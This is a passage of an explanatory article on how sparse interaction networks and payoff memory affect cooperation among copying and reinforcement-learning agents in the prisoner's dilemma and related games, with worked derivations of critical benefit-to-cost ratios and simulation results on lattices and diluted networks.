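# How sparse interaction networks and memory of past rewards affect cooperation among learning agents

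## The game, the agents and the two questions

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread or disappear in a population when the payoff from each behaviour depends on what others do. One of its oldest problems is explaining cooperation. Helping lowers the helper's own payoff, so an individual that accepts help and gives none does better than one that helps, yet animals and people often help one another. Researchers study the problem with populations of agents, simple computer programs that play a game repeatedly and change their behaviour by a fixed rule.

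The two questions are whether agents cooperate more when each meets only a few others, and whether they cooperate more when each acts on a record of past payoffs or moves instead of only its latest payoff. The answers depend on how the agents learn and on what an author means by "few" and "record", since both words cover several quite different set-ups.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

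In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S.

The donation game is the simplest version. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a defector pays and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the player in the left-hand column earns:

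| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 (R = b − c) | −1 (S = −c) |
| **Defect** | 3 (T = b) | 0 (P = 0) |

Whatever the partner does, a player earns exactly 1 more by defecting, because defecting saves the cost of cooperating. If both players reason this way, each gets 0, when they could have had 2. For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation. This game meets the condition, since 2R is 4 and T + S is 2.

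Notation varies between papers. *Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) rescales the donation game so that R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r = c/(b − c). The game in the table has r = 0.5. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs but writes b for r, so its standard value of 0.1 means that the benefit is eleven times the cost, a mild dilemma. *The Emergence of Cooperation in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma* (Di, Guan and colleagues, 2024) varies T and S separately, so the gain from defecting can depend on what the partner does, and no single ratio b/c describes the game.

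### Why cooperation dies out when everyone meets everyone

In a well-mixed population every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator then earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection in a very large population, makes a behaviour grow when it earns more than the population average:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of cooperators − payoff of defectors) = −c·x(1 − x)

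The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so x falls to zero. Cooperators and defectors receive the benefit b equally often, so it cancels out, and increasing it cannot prevent this decline. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks*, solve the equation for b = 1.8 and c = 0.3, starting with 95 per cent cooperators. Defectors are in the majority by about time 10, and almost no cooperators remain by time 30. The defectors' payoff, bx, falls as cooperators disappear.

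In their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth derive the same equation from a rule for individual agents called "proportional imitation". An agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other and, if the other earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Pairs of a cooperator and a defector come up at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). The defector in such a pair always earns c more, so only the cooperator ever has a reason to switch.

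Cooperators also earn less than defectors in small populations. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) finds that in a group of N agents the gap is c + b/(N − 1), however many of them cooperate. The b/(N − 1) term arises because a cooperator cannot meet itself, and so has one fewer cooperator to benefit from than a defector does. With 100 agents and the payoffs in the table, the gap is 1.03.

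The argument assumes that agents meet at random across the whole population and revise their behaviour based only on current payoffs. Sparse networks remove the first assumption, and memory of past rewards removes the second.

### Networks

In a network, each agent is a node, and links connect some pairs of nodes. An agent plays only with its neighbours, the agents it is linked to, and its number of neighbours is its degree, k. A well-mixed population corresponds to the complete graph, in which every node is linked to every other. A network is sparse when each agent is linked to only a small share of the population. On a grid of 2,500 agents with four neighbours each, that share is 0.16 per cent.

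A regular lattice has the same pattern of links everywhere. On the square lattice each agent has four neighbours, or eight if diagonals count, and simulations usually join opposite edges so that no agent sits on a border. In a random graph, links are placed at random. The random regular graph is a variant in which every agent has the same degree but its neighbours may be anywhere in the population, so the short loops typical of a lattice are rare. A scale-free graph has many agents with few links and a few hubs with very many. The usual method of building one, devised by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, adds nodes one at a time and links each new one preferentially to nodes that already have many links. For a scale-free graph, k normally means the average degree, which is a poor guide to the degree of any particular agent.

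### Agents that copy

Most of the theory concerns imitation. In the version Hauert and Szabó use, agent x looks at one randomly chosen neighbour y and adopts y's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(P<sub>y</sub> − P<sub>x</sub>)/K))

where P<sub>x</sub> and P<sub>y</sub> are the two agents' total payoffs from all their games and K is the amount of noise. Take a cooperator on the square lattice with two cooperating neighbours. It earns 2 × 3 − 4 × 1 = 2. One of its defecting neighbours has a single cooperator beside it and earns 3. With K = 1 the cooperator copies the defector with probability 0.73, and with K = 0.1 it is almost certain to. Copying can also go the wrong way. If the defector is the one revising, it adopts cooperation with probability 0.27 when K = 1.

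*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, uses death–birth updating. A randomly chosen agent gives up its place, and its neighbours compete to fill it in proportion to their fitness, 1 − w + wP, where P is the game payoff and w sets how much it matters. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* interprets the same step as social learning, with an agent deciding to reconsider its behaviour and then choosing among its neighbours' behaviours. In one of the first paper's examples, a vacant node has four cooperating and four defecting neighbours. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the cooperators' total fitness is 4.10 and the defectors' is 4.05, so the node becomes a cooperator with probability 50.3 per cent. Theorists call this regime weak selection. Each game changes the odds only slightly, so an advantage shows only over very many updates.

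Rules of this kind require an agent to know what its neighbours earn. In their standard form, they also use only current payoffs, and they cannot bring back a behaviour that has died out because no agent is left to copy it from.

### Agents that learn from their own rewards

A reinforcement learner tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that gave it higher payoffs, without observing what others earn. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe this kind of learning as introspective and copying as "looking outward".

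The algorithm they treat as the mainstream choice is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state, meaning each situation it can tell apart, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run payoff from taking action a in state s. After each round the agent revises the one entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the payoff just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets the weight of the newest experience, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of what the agent expects to earn later. Normally the agent takes the action with the higher entry, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks an action at random. Common settings are α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

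One update shows how the parts work together. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of learners, and in one version the state is the partner's last move. Suppose that after some play an agent's table is:

| Partner's last move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 10 | 12 |
| Defected | 8 | 9 |

The partner cooperated last time, so the agent looks at the top row and defects. This time the partner defects too. The payoff is 0, and the new state is "defected", whose best entry is 9. The entry of 12 becomes 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 9) = 11.61. This is still higher than the entry for cooperating, so the agent will defect again the next time its partner has cooperated. If the other entries don't change, the value falls below 10 after seven such updates, including this one. With α = 1, one update would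 be enough, because the entry would drop straight to 8.1.

A small α therefore gives the agent a long memory of payoffs, even though it stores no list of past rounds. This is easier to see in the learner used by Di and colleagues, which has no states and no γ. It keeps one running value for cooperating and one for defecting, and moves the value of the action it has just taken a fraction α of the way towards the payoff received. With α = 0.1, the newest payoff from an action has a weight of 10 per cent, the one before it 9 per cent, and the one before that 8.1 per cent. γ concerns the future and is not a form of memory. How α and γ affect cooperation is a separate question.

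### What "sparse" can mean

In the simplest sense, a population is sparse when each agent always interacts with the same few neighbours. Ku and colleagues vary the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 on a lattice.

An agent may instead meet few opponents per round but draw new ones every time. Di and colleagues let each of 10,000 agents play n randomly chosen others in each round. Szabó and Fáth note that when partners change at random, a large population of copying agents behaves as if it were well mixed, even if each agent plays only a handful of games. Fixed partners allow cooperators to gather in clusters. Whether partners are fixed can also make a large difference for learning agents. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests learners whose rewards depend partly on reputation. With a temptation of T = 1.37, and R and the other payoffs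 unchanged, cooperation was 0.15 among agents with four fixed neighbours and about 0.98 among agents that drew four new opponents each round.

Leaving some sites of a lattice empty also makes the network sparse. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places Q-learners on such a lattice. If half the sites of a square lattice are empty, an agent has two neighbours on average, but about one agent in sixteen has none and some still have four. Removing links at random while keeping every agent also thins a network, but Szabó and Fáth treat it as a separate operation.

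Finally, an agent may have few others to observe. The interaction network determines who plays with whom, and the learning network determines who can observe and copy whom. Most models use one network for both. *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods* (2007) keeps the interaction network fixed as a square lattice and varies the size of the learning network. For Q-learners, the corresponding quantity is the number of neighbours whose moves enter the state. In the model of Ku and colleagues, the state is the number of cooperating neighbours, so an agent with k neighbours must learn 2(k + 1) Q-table entries, or 10 for four neighbours and 26 for twelve. They interpret the number of neighbours as an amount of information, but it is also the number of games each agent plays. Because the two rise together, their experiment cannot separate their effects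 on cooperation.

### What "history" can mean

Payoff memory is a record of past rewards, usually one that gives older rewards less weight, as the Q-values above do. Copying agents can also have payoff memory if they compare payoffs added up over several rounds instead of only the latest ones.

Move memory is a record of what the players did. Its length n is the number of past rounds on which the next move depends. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move, so its memory has length one. It doesn't use payoffs. A Q-learner whose state is its partner's last move has both kinds of memory, because the state holds the move and the table holds the payoffs. The two can vary independently, so a report that "memory" helped or hurt cooperation is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the experimenters changed.

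Experience with a particular partner also includes who that partner was. An agent that knows only that three of its neighbours cooperated, but not which ones, cannot reward those three. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) separates history length from identity by giving its learners action histories of different lengths, with and without the opponent's identity. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents use long-term experience to choose whom to play with.

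### How to measure cooperation

Studies of learning agents mostly report the long-run share of cooperative moves. Ku and colleagues run their populations for two million rounds, count the share of cooperators over the last 10,000, and average over 50 runs. Di and colleagues average over 1,000 steps because the share of cooperators in their model rises and falls periodically, so an intermediate average there does not mean that the share is steady. Exploration also keeps the share above zero, since an agent that always prefers to defect but acts at random one time in a hundred will still cooperate in 0.5 per cent of rounds.

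Mathematical work on copying agents more often uses the fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator placed at random in a population of defectors eventually takes over. If payoffs had no effect, this chance would be 1/N, because each of the N agents would be equally likely to have its strategy spread to the whole population. Ohtsuki and colleagues count cooperation as favoured when a lone cooperator's chance exceeds 1/N and a lone defector's chance among cooperators is below 1/N. Other work, such as *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, compares the two chances directly. The critical ratio, (b/c)*, is the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperators pass whichever test is used.

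Cooperation can be "favoured" in this sense and still usually die out. In a population of 100, a takeover chance of 1.2 per cent is enough, even though the cooperators then disappear in almost 99 of every 100 runs. The test also assumes that one behaviour eventually takes over the whole population and stays, which never happens among agents that keep exploring. A critical ratio from a copying model and a cooperation level from a learning model therefore measure different things, and they need not rise and fall together.

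## How few neighbours help cooperators when agents copy each other

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which agents on a grid play only against their neighbours. Cooperators survived, although the agents had no memory and could not recognise, reward or punish anyone. Theorists now call this effect network reciprocity. On a network, cooperators can form clusters where they mostly help each other, and the gains inside a cluster can make up for the losses at its edge.

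### Clusters on a lattice

*Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) describes a model in which agents fill a square lattice. In every round, each agent plays its eight neighbours and adds up its payoffs. All agents then update at the same time, each adopting the behaviour of whoever scored highest among itself and its neighbours. The model has no randomness, so the starting pattern and the payoffs determine everything that follows.

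The payoffs are R = 1, S = 0 and P ≈ 0, and only the temptation T (Nowak's b) varies. Because S and P are nearly equal, an agent facing a defector loses almost nothing by cooperating. This makes the dilemma milder than the donation game, where defecting saves the cost c against any partner.

A lone cooperator earns 0 while the defectors around it each earn T, so it disappears after one round. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defectors beside the block touch at most two of its members and earn at most 2T. If T is below 1.5, the cooperators score higher and the block grows to 16 agents, then to 36. A three-by-three block can grow at a higher T, because the cooperator in the middle of each side earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 3T. Its sides advance as long as T is below 5/3.

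Defectors can spread too. A single defector among cooperators earns 8T and converts all eight neighbours, but the nine defectors then earn less because they are next to each other. Those at the corners of the block have five cooperating neighbours and earn 5T, and those in the middle of the sides have three and earn 3T. Cooperators further out have only cooperating neighbours and earn 8. The block therefore grows only if 5T is more than 8, that is, if T is above 1.6.

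When T is between 1.6 and 5/3, cooperators win along straight boundaries and defectors win at corners. Clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking up, but on a lattice of 10,000 agents the share of cooperators stays close to 30 per cent for most starting patterns. Cooperators dominate below 1.6 and defectors dominate above 5/3, and in both ranges the final share depends strongly on the starting pattern. At T = 1.7, for example, a few static clusters of cooperators can survive among a majority of defectors.

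These boundaries depend on the grid and on whether agents also play against themselves. With four neighbours instead of eight, the range of constant change runs from 4/3 to 3/2, and Nowak finds no such range on a hexagonal lattice. In the 1992 paper each agent also played a game against itself, which adds 1 to every cooperator's score and moves the range to between 1.8 and 2. Eleni Nisioti's post *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, which reproduces the paper's simulations, shows the chaotic patterns at T = 1.9. *Effects of space in 2×2 games* (Hauert, 2002) systematically compared spatial and well-mixed populations and found that space helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma over a "small but important parameter range".

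### Why the benefit must exceed k times the cost

The lattice results come from counting payoffs in particular shapes, which gives no general rule for other networks. Ohtsuki and colleagues found such a rule by using the donation game and death–birth updating, in which neighbours compete to fill a vacated site. Ohtsuki and colleagues assume that the population is much larger than k, that every agent has k neighbours and that selection is weak. Under these conditions selection favours cooperation if

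b/c > k

The argument compares a cooperator and a defector that are both next to the vacated site. Each has k neighbours, made up of the vacated site and k − 1 others. The agent that used to occupy the site gave the same to both competitors, so its contribution cancels out. The cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours. Let q<sub>CC</sub> be the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator, and q<sub>CD</sub> the same chance for a neighbour of a defector. Leaving out the vacated site's contribution, the payoffs are:

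- cooperator: b(k − 1)q<sub>CC</sub> − kc
- defector: b(k − 1)q<sub>CD</sub>

The remaining step is to work out how many more cooperating neighbours the cooperator has. Under weak selection agents copy almost at random, so the clustering is nearly the same as it would be if payoffs had no effect. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate it with pair approximation, which tracks linked pairs of agents and ignores larger patterns.

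A link between two cooperators can form when a defector copies a cooperating neighbour. The link to the agent it copied becomes one, and so do its links to any other cooperators, of which there are (k − 1)q<sub>CD</sub> on average. Such links disappear when a cooperator copies a defecting neighbour, and it then loses (k − 1)q<sub>CC</sub> of them on average. Random copying makes the two events equally common, so the number of these links settles when

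1 + (k − 1)q<sub>CD</sub> = (k − 1)q<sub>CC</sub>

A cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has. The extra cooperator is the agent that was the source of the copy. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is therefore b − kc, which is positive when b/c exceeds k.

Suppose k = 4, half the population cooperates, and a cooperator and a defector are competing for a site. The cooperator has two cooperators among its three other neighbours, and the defector has one. With b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 3 × 2 − 4 = 2 and the defector earns 3, so the defector is slightly more likely to take the site. With b = 5, the payoffs are 6 and 5, so the cooperator is slightly more likely to take it.

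In this calculation, few neighbours help because clustering gives a cooperator one extra benefit however many neighbours it has, while its costs rise with every link. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare the result with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping relatives if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is relatedness. In their model, 1/k takes the place of r.

They tested the rule by simulation on cycles, lattices, random regular graphs, random graphs and scale-free networks, with 100 or 500 agents and average degrees from 2 to 10. For each setting, they ran a million simulations that each started with a single cooperator, and counted how often cooperators took over. The results agreed well with the rule, but the simulated threshold was usually a little above k. The gap was larger for the smaller population and largest for networks with unequal degrees and an average of ten neighbours.

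Pair approximation is exact only for networks without loops, so the original derivation was not a proof. Chen (2011) proved the rule for all large regular graphs in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, whether the population starts with one cooperator or many in random positions. Chen's formula also gives the probability that a lone cooperator takes over. For 100 agents with four neighbours each, c = 1 and a selection strength of w = 0.01, this is about 1.34 per cent when b = 5 and about 0.42 per cent when b = 3, compared with 1 per cent if payoffs had no effect.

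### Small populations

The rule b/c > k applies when the population is much larger than the neighbourhood. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived the version for a population of any size N:

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

For 25 agents with four neighbours each, the critical ratio is 23/4.25, or about 5.4. With eight neighbours each, it is 23/1.125, or about 20.4. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (Zhao, Zhou and Li, 2026) reports the same value, 20.44, for a lattice with eight neighbours per agent. The table gives the critical ratio for other cases.

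| Neighbours (k) | 25 agents | 100 agents | 2,500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 20.4 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 276 | 15.5 | 12.1 |
| 16 | negative | 23.1 | 16.2 |

The number of neighbours each agent has affects cooperation in both large and small populations, but the share of the population they make up matters only in small ones. When an agent has 24 possible neighbours, being connected to eight of them is already enough to make cooperation very hard to sustain.

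When k is larger than N/2, the formula gives a negative ratio, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. In such a dense network, a cooperator competes for vacated sites mostly with its own neighbours, so its help goes to its competitors. The negative ratio means selection can instead favour spite, which is harming others at a cost to oneself. On the complete graph, where k = N − 1, the formula reduces to 1 − N. This matches the result for a well-mixed population, where the payoff gap of c + b/(N − 1) is zero only if b = −(N − 1)c.

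Taylor and colleagues checked the formula on networks with three neighbours per agent and populations of 6 to 20, running 10,000 simulations for each combination of population size and benefit. Helping reduced an agent's reproduction by a tenth of its baseline, so selection was not especially weak, but the formula still accurately predicted where cooperation would spread. For ten agents arranged as two linked rings of five, the critical ratio is 6, twice the number of neighbours.

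The formula describes a single mutant or a random arrangement, but with only a few agents the starting positions can change the result. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (2016) includes a network of eight agents with four neighbours each, the borderline case k = N/2. Selection never favours a lone cooperator there, but it can favour certain arrangements of several cooperators if the benefit is high enough.

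For regular networks, the formula depends only on N and k, so a square lattice, with its many short loops, has the same critical ratio as a random regular graph of the same size and degree. The pattern of loops does matter when agents play in groups. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyses a public goods game in which each agent forms a group with all its neighbours, cooperators pay into a pool, and the group multiplies the pool and shares it equally. According to its formula, with four neighbours per agent, a large population and death–birth updating, cooperation needs a multiplier above 3.6 if no two neighbours of an agent are linked to each other, but 2.9 is enough if half of such pairs are linked.

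### Networks in general

In real networks, agents rarely all have the same number of neighbours or equally strong ties. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact condition under which weak selection favours cooperation on any network with death–birth updating. They average each agent's payoff over its neighbours instead of summing it, and allow weighted links, so agents can interact with some neighbours more often than others.

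Selection favours cooperation if a cooperator has a higher average payoff over the whole process than an agent two steps away. These two agents are compared because they compete for the site between them. The cooperator always pays c, and receives b whenever its neighbour cooperates. The agent two steps away pays c only while it cooperates, and receives b whenever its own neighbour, three steps from the original cooperator, cooperates.

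This depends on how long agents at different distances behave differently from each other. Let t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and t<sub>3</sub> be the average total time for which an agent's behaviour differs from that of an agent one, two or three random steps away. Then

(b/c)* = t<sub>2</sub>/(t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)

Allen and colleagues calculate the times by tracing behaviour back to its source. An agent copied a neighbour, which had copied one of its own neighbours, and so on, so the line of sources moves at random through the network. The time for which two agents differ equals the average time their lines take to meet. Solving a set of linear equations gives these times for any network.

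*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives t<sub>1</sub> = N − 1, t<sub>2</sub> = N − 2 and t<sub>3</sub> = N + N/k − 3 for regular networks. With 25 agents and four neighbours each, these times are 24, 23 and 28.25, so t<sub>2</sub>/(t<sub>3</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>) = 23/4.25, which is again about 5.4. If t<sub>3</sub> is not larger than t<sub>1</sub>, an agent three steps away is at least as likely to share the cooperator's behaviour as a direct neighbour. Clustering then gives the cooperator no advantage, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

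Strong pairwise ties help cooperation most. Allen and colleagues measure them by the chance that, if an agent picks a neighbour in proportion to the strength of its links, that neighbour, picking the same way, would pick it back. On a regular network with equal links this chance is 1/k, and for many networks the critical ratio is 1 divided by a weighted average of these chances. A network can therefore be dense and still support cooperation. For example, if 100 agents all interact with each other, but each has one partner with whom it interacts 100 times as often as with anyone else, the critical ratio is about 4.1, close to that of a network with four neighbours per agent. If all the links were equal, selection would never favour cooperation. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) uses the term "effective degree" for the effective number of neighbours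 on weighted networks in which every agent's links have the same total weight.

Conversely, a network can have very few links and never support cooperation. In a star, every agent is linked only to a central hub. No connected network of the same size has fewer links, but t<sub>3</sub> equals t<sub>1</sub>, because a walk of one or three steps always runs between the hub and an outer agent. Linking the hubs of two large stars lowers the critical ratio to 2.5. Linking the hubs of many stars to each other lowers it to 1.5, which is below the average of two neighbours per agent.

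Allen and colleagues also computed the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. Selection can favour cooperation on 71 per cent of them if the benefit is high enough, and the critical ratio was above the average degree in all of those. Cooperation generally became harder and finally impossible as the average degree rose. Networks with the same average degree still differed widely, and even two small networks with identical lists of degrees could have different critical ratios.

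A network with a lower critical ratio is also not necessarily better for cooperators. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that the ratio marks where selection begins to help cooperators, but not how much their chance of taking over rises beyond that point.

### When agents compare themselves with a neighbour

The advantage of having few neighbours depends on which agents compete. Under death–birth updating, an agent gives up its place regardless of its own payoff, and its neighbours compete to fill it. In many other models, two adjacent agents compete and one copies the other.

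The defector still does better if it and the cooperator in the earlier example, with four neighbours each and half the population cooperating, are neighbours. The cooperator has two cooperators among its three other neighbours. The defector has only one among its other three, but the cooperator next to it makes two. Both receive 2b, but the cooperator loses 4c by helping its neighbours. Clustering gives the cooperator one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, but the cooperator's help to the defector offsets this, so the defector is always ahead by kc.

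Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation under birth–death updating, in which a high-scoring agent is more likely to reproduce and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Taylor and colleagues showed that on networks that look the same from every pair of agents, the critical ratio is 1 − N, as in a well-mixed population, so the structure makes no difference.

The same holds for pairwise comparison with one random neighbour, the copying rule that Hauert and Szabó use and one of the most common in simulations. Wang and colleagues give its critical ratio on regular networks as 1 − N, so under weak selection an agent that compares itself with one neighbour is no more likely to end up cooperating on a sparse network than in a well-mixed population.

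Wang and colleagues also analyse the rules in between. In their model, an agent observes some of its neighbours and gives its own payoff a certain weight when deciding whether to copy one of them. The table shows the critical ratios their formula gives for a large population with four neighbours per agent.

| Neighbours observed | Agent ignores its own payoff | Agent weighs its own payoff like a neighbour's |
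|---|---|---|
| 1 | payoffs have no effect | never favoured |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

The bottom right-hand value is for the rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation updating, which has a critical ratio of k + 2. The more an agent attends to its own payoff, the more the outcome depends on comparisons between adjacent agents, which cooperators lose. Observing more neighbours partly offsets this by adding competition between those neighbours. If agents ignore their own payoffs, the number of neighbours they observe does not matter, as long as it is at least two.

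These results come from keeping the number of games fixed and changing only what agents can see. Having few neighbours to play with therefore helps cooperators under some copying rules, while having few neighbours to observe can hurt them or have no effect. Zhao and colleagues also find effects when some agents can observe many more neighbours than others, but that is part of the separate question of learning networks.

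### The snowdrift game

In the prisoner's dilemma, a well-mixed population ends with no cooperators, so network structure can hardly reduce cooperation further. It has more room to do so in the snowdrift game, also called the hawk–dove game or chicken. In this game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. If both shovel, they share the work. If only one does, both get home but the shoveller does all the work.

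Suppose getting home is worth 5 and clearing the road costs 4. The payoffs are then R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0. Against a defector, an agent now earns more by cooperating (1) than by defecting (0). In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns 1 + 2x on average and a defector 5x. The two are equal at x = 1/3, so a third of the population cooperates in the long run.

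Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli simulated the snowdrift game on lattices in 2004 and found that spatial structure often reduces cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki, 2025) summarises their result as showing that cooperation can fall below its level in a well-mixed population. In the simulations of *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, on the interactive modelling site EvoLudo, space can promote, inhibit or eliminate cooperation in snowdrift games.

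On a square lattice with four neighbours, a lone cooperator earns 4 × 1 = 4. Each neighbouring defector exploits it once and earns 5, so when the cooperator compares itself with a neighbour, it is more likely to copy the neighbour than to be copied. In a large well-mixed population, the cooperator also earns 4 from four games, but the typical defector never meets it and earns nothing, so cooperation spreads. On a lattice, a cooperator helps only the few agents it then competes with. Larger clusters of cooperators do better, but in a game where the best move is the opposite of one's partner's, cooperators gain less from clustering than they do in the prisoner's dilemma.

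The result also depends on the copying rule. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for death–birth updating under weak selection that covers games other than the donation game. Under this condition, with the payoffs above, cooperation does better than defection if each agent has fewer than seven neighbours, and worse if it has more than seven. Hauert and Doebeli's agents instead compared themselves with a single neighbour and responded strongly to payoffs. Their snowdrift result therefore shows that network reciprocity can fail, but not that sparse networks always harm cooperation in this game.

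### What weak selection leaves out

Nearly all the formulas above assume that the game has only a slight influence on whom agents copy. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify this by noting that the game is only one of many things that affect an individual's success. The assumption also makes the mathematics possible, because theorists can work out how cooperators cluster when copying ignores payoffs, then add the effect of payoffs as a small correction. The cooperator's one extra cooperating neighbour comes from random copying. When payoffs matter more, they also change how cooperators cluster.

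The formulas remain useful somewhat beyond the limit. Allen and colleagues simulated four types of network with 100 agents in which cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5 per cent of its baseline, which matches measurements of a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The critical ratio the formulas predicted was still highly accurate. For selection of arbitrary strength, however, no efficient method works for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, so researchers have to rely on simulations or special cases.

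Strong selection can also change whether having few neighbours helps cooperators. In Nowak and May's lattice, agents always copy the highest scorer, so a lone cooperator vanishes in one round. Its chance of taking over is zero for every value of T, so by the fixation test selection never favours cooperation. Yet cooperators that start in clusters can survive indefinitely. Similarly, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation under weak selection, but in Hauert and Szabó's simulations of it with little noise, cooperators persist on a square lattice when the cost of helping is small enough.

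In the random networks of Allen and colleagues, differences in degree, such as those hubs create, tend to raise the critical ratio above the average degree. But *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* cites earlier work in which networks with unequal degrees greatly increased the survival of cooperators when the game payoff alone determined fitness.

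## Fewer agents, fewer links or less to observe

The rule b/c > k covers only the number of links, and it applies only when selection is weak and agents copy the same neighbours they play with. Outside those conditions, having fewer agents, fewer links or fewer neighbours to observe can help cooperators, harm them or make no difference.

### Empty sites

If agents occupy only 30 per cent of the sites of a square lattice at random, most of them belong to small, disconnected clusters. As more sites fill, the clusters grow and merge, and at a certain density one cluster spans the whole lattice. Statistical physicists call this density the percolation threshold. On a large square lattice it is about 0.59, which gives each agent 2.4 neighbours on average.

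Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *If players are sparse social dilemmas are too*, simulated the prisoner's dilemma on partly filled lattices, using payoffs like Nowak and May's. Half of the agents cooperated at the start, and each agent compared itself to one random neighbour, with little noise. On all four lattices, the share of cooperators was highest at an intermediate density, a little above the percolation threshold, provided the temptation T was not too high.

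When almost every site is empty, agents have no neighbours to copy, and the share of cooperators stays at its starting value of one half. With a few more agents, small islands form. Defectors take over the islands they share with cooperators but cannot spread beyond them, so cooperation falls in the same way for every T. At higher densities, the outcome depends on T. If T is high, defectors exploit the additional cooperators, and cooperation keeps falling. If T is lower, cooperators can form large clusters, and the remaining gaps limit how many defectors can reach them. Cooperation then rises to its peak and falls again as the gaps fill.

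The paper gives percolation thresholds of 0.5 for the square lattice, 0.35 for the triangular, 0.65 for the honeycomb and 0.25 for the cubic. These are the standard values for lattices that lose links at random. The thresholds for lattices that lose agents are higher, at about 0.59, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.31. Both sets rank the lattices in the same order, which matches the simulations, in which the honeycomb lattice needed the highest density and the cubic lattice the lowest.

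In *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation* (2012), the same researchers simulated the public goods game on partly filled lattices. The best density for cooperation was about 0.62 on the square lattice, where the threshold for missing agents is 0.59, and about 0.55 on the triangular lattice, where it is 0.50. On the square lattice, the cooperators formed one connected cluster at a density of 0.71. At 0.4, empty sites separated them into isolated clusters. At 0.95, defectors separated them, and the level of cooperation was equal to that at 0.4.

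Empty sites also make cooperation easier in the public goods game by shrinking the groups. With a multiplier of 4, a cooperator in a full group of five gets back 0.8 for every unit it contributes, while one in a group of three gets back 1.33 and so gains by contributing. Some of the extra cooperation probably comes from smaller groups rather than from clustering. However, cooperation also peaks in the prisoner's dilemma, where each game always involves two agents and this effect is absent.

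The peak depends on copying. Wang, Szolnoki and Perc also tested "myopic" agents, which compare their payoff with what the other move would have earned against the same neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among these agents fell as the lattice filled up, without a peak. Successful behaviour cannot spread between myopic agents, so a connected path makes no difference. Reward learners do not copy either, but how they behave on diluted lattices is a separate question. The peak was also hard to see when agents always copied their highest-scoring neighbour, because the lattice often froze in a pattern that depended on the starting positions. A small chance of error brought the peak back.

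### Wider neighbourhoods

Removing agents changes both the number of neighbours and the pattern of connections. Other studies keep every site filled and let agents play with more distant agents.

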